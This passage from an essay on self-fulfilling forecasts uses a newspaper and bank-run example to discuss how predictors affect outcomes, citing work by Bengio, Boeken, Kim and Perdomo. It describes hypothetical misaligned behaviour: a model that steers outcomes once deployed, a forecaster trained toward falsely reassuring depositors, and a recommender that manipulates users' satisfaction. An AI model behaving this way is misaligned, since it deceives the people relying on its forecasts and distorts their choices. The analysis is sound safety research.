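The predictor still has to account for its own influence. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing a forecast as an action whose effects the predictor can estimate, just as it would estimate the effects of a drug. It could estimate that if the newspaper announces 10%, a run follows 10% of the time, that if it announces 90%, a run follows 90% of the time, and so on. Separate code, called the scaffold, then picks among the accurate forecasts using explicit criteria that people can audit. If no forecast would be accurate, the scaffold picks one with approximately the smallest gap between the announced probability and the resulting one. With a criterion that favours safety, it would publish 10%. Whether the bank is more likely to survive or collapse then depends on a written rule rather than on where training started.

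To do this, the predictor must know the response function, including for forecasts that no newspaper has ever published. The same obstacle stopped an operator from estimating the steering term from past records. A fixed dataset may contain little evidence on how depositors would react to an announcement of 90%. A careful predictor would then report its uncertainty, and the scaffold would have to choose with poor information.

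*Joint Scoring Rules* raises a different concern about training on historical data alone. A model might learn to aim for accuracy in general, then start steering when deployed where its predictions have effects. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor able to pursue a difficult harmful goal would have to make many coordinated errors, and that few possible predictors at any given level of training loss would do so. Training that ignores consequences does not directly select for those few. They prove that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, times the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If the share were one in a million and training raised it at most tenfold, the chance would be at most one in 100,000.

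Multiplying the two numbers is valid, but nobody has measured either one. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, in an argument they call semi-formal. They have specified requirements for turning raw text into the dataset but have not given a finished method.

The theorem also covers only harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. Bank runs don't fit this condition well, because one published forecast may be enough to cause a run, and a 90% forecast that does so isn't a mistake. Protection against self-fulfilling forecasts comes instead from the scaffold's criteria and a separate check that withholds answers likely to cause harm.

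### Choosing the outcome on purpose

If someone has to choose among the accurate forecasts anyway, the operator could make that choice by adding a penalty to the loss for the outcome it wants to avoid. Suppose the newspaper keeps the squared loss but adds 0.03 whenever a run occurs. This small penalty changes the forecaster's best announcement from 100% to about 3%, which lowers the chance of a run from 94.6% to about 8%.

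Penalizing the newspaper more for runs leads it to falsely reassure depositors. If it cared only about preventing runs, its best announcement would be about 0.7%, but a run would then follow 8.1% of the time, more than ten times the announced risk. Compared with the honest forecast of 10%, the lie would prevent only about two runs per hundred announcements.

Combining this idea with the gap penalty works better. If the loss is (p − R(p))² plus 0.01 for each run, the best forecast is about 9.5%, and a run follows 9.8% of the time. The gap penalty keeps the forecast almost accurate, and the small penalty for runs favors the accurate forecast that leads to the fewest runs. The newspaper would still need repeated outcomes to estimate the gap. It would also need a forecaster that searches widely, because one that started at 60% and took only small steps would stop at about 49%.

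Boeken and colleagues describe a similar combination for a regulator choosing between actions. The forecaster's main reward is the regulator's own utility, say 1 if the bank survives and 0 if it fails. This reward alone removes the incentive to lie about the loan, but it doesn't produce informative forecasts. A forecaster who said that a run was 1% likely with a loan and 2% likely without one would earn as much as an honest one, because the regulator would lend after either forecast.

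They therefore add an accuracy bonus too small to affect the choice. Lending gives the bank a 70% chance of survival and refusing gives it 10%, a difference of 0.6 in expected utility. If the bonus varies by less than 0.6, no gain in accuracy can make up for leading the regulator to the wrong option, so the forecaster does best to be honest about the loan. The regulator has to know in advance that the options differ by more than the bonus can vary. That assumption is reasonable for a risky operation or a bank rescue, but not for two options of nearly equal value.

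Michael Kim and Juan Perdomo, also in 2022, considered predictions that change people's outcomes but not their features. They showed how to train one predictor that can serve many objectives, including ones that value good outcomes as well as accurate forecasts. The predictor learns how outcomes depend on decisions, and each user then applies their own loss function. A school could use it to raise graduation rates while a researcher used it to forecast them. Someone still has to choose what to value, but they can do so after training.

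According to *Joint Scoring Rules*, the main weakness of rewarding a forecaster for utility is that people find it hard to specify what they value. The paper adds that outcomes can change a decision-maker's preferences or their ability to report them honestly. A recommender rewarded for its users' reported satisfaction could increase its reward by making them easier to satisfy, the danger Russell described.

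Even in the bank example, preventing a run is not always clearly good. A run is bad for a sound bank, but if the bank is already insolvent, a forecast that keeps depositors calm may only delay its closure while it loses more of their money. Depositors who would have withdrawn in time are worse off, and those who would have been last in the queue may be better off. An operator who adds a penalty of 0.01 for each run favors one group over the other, probably without asking either.
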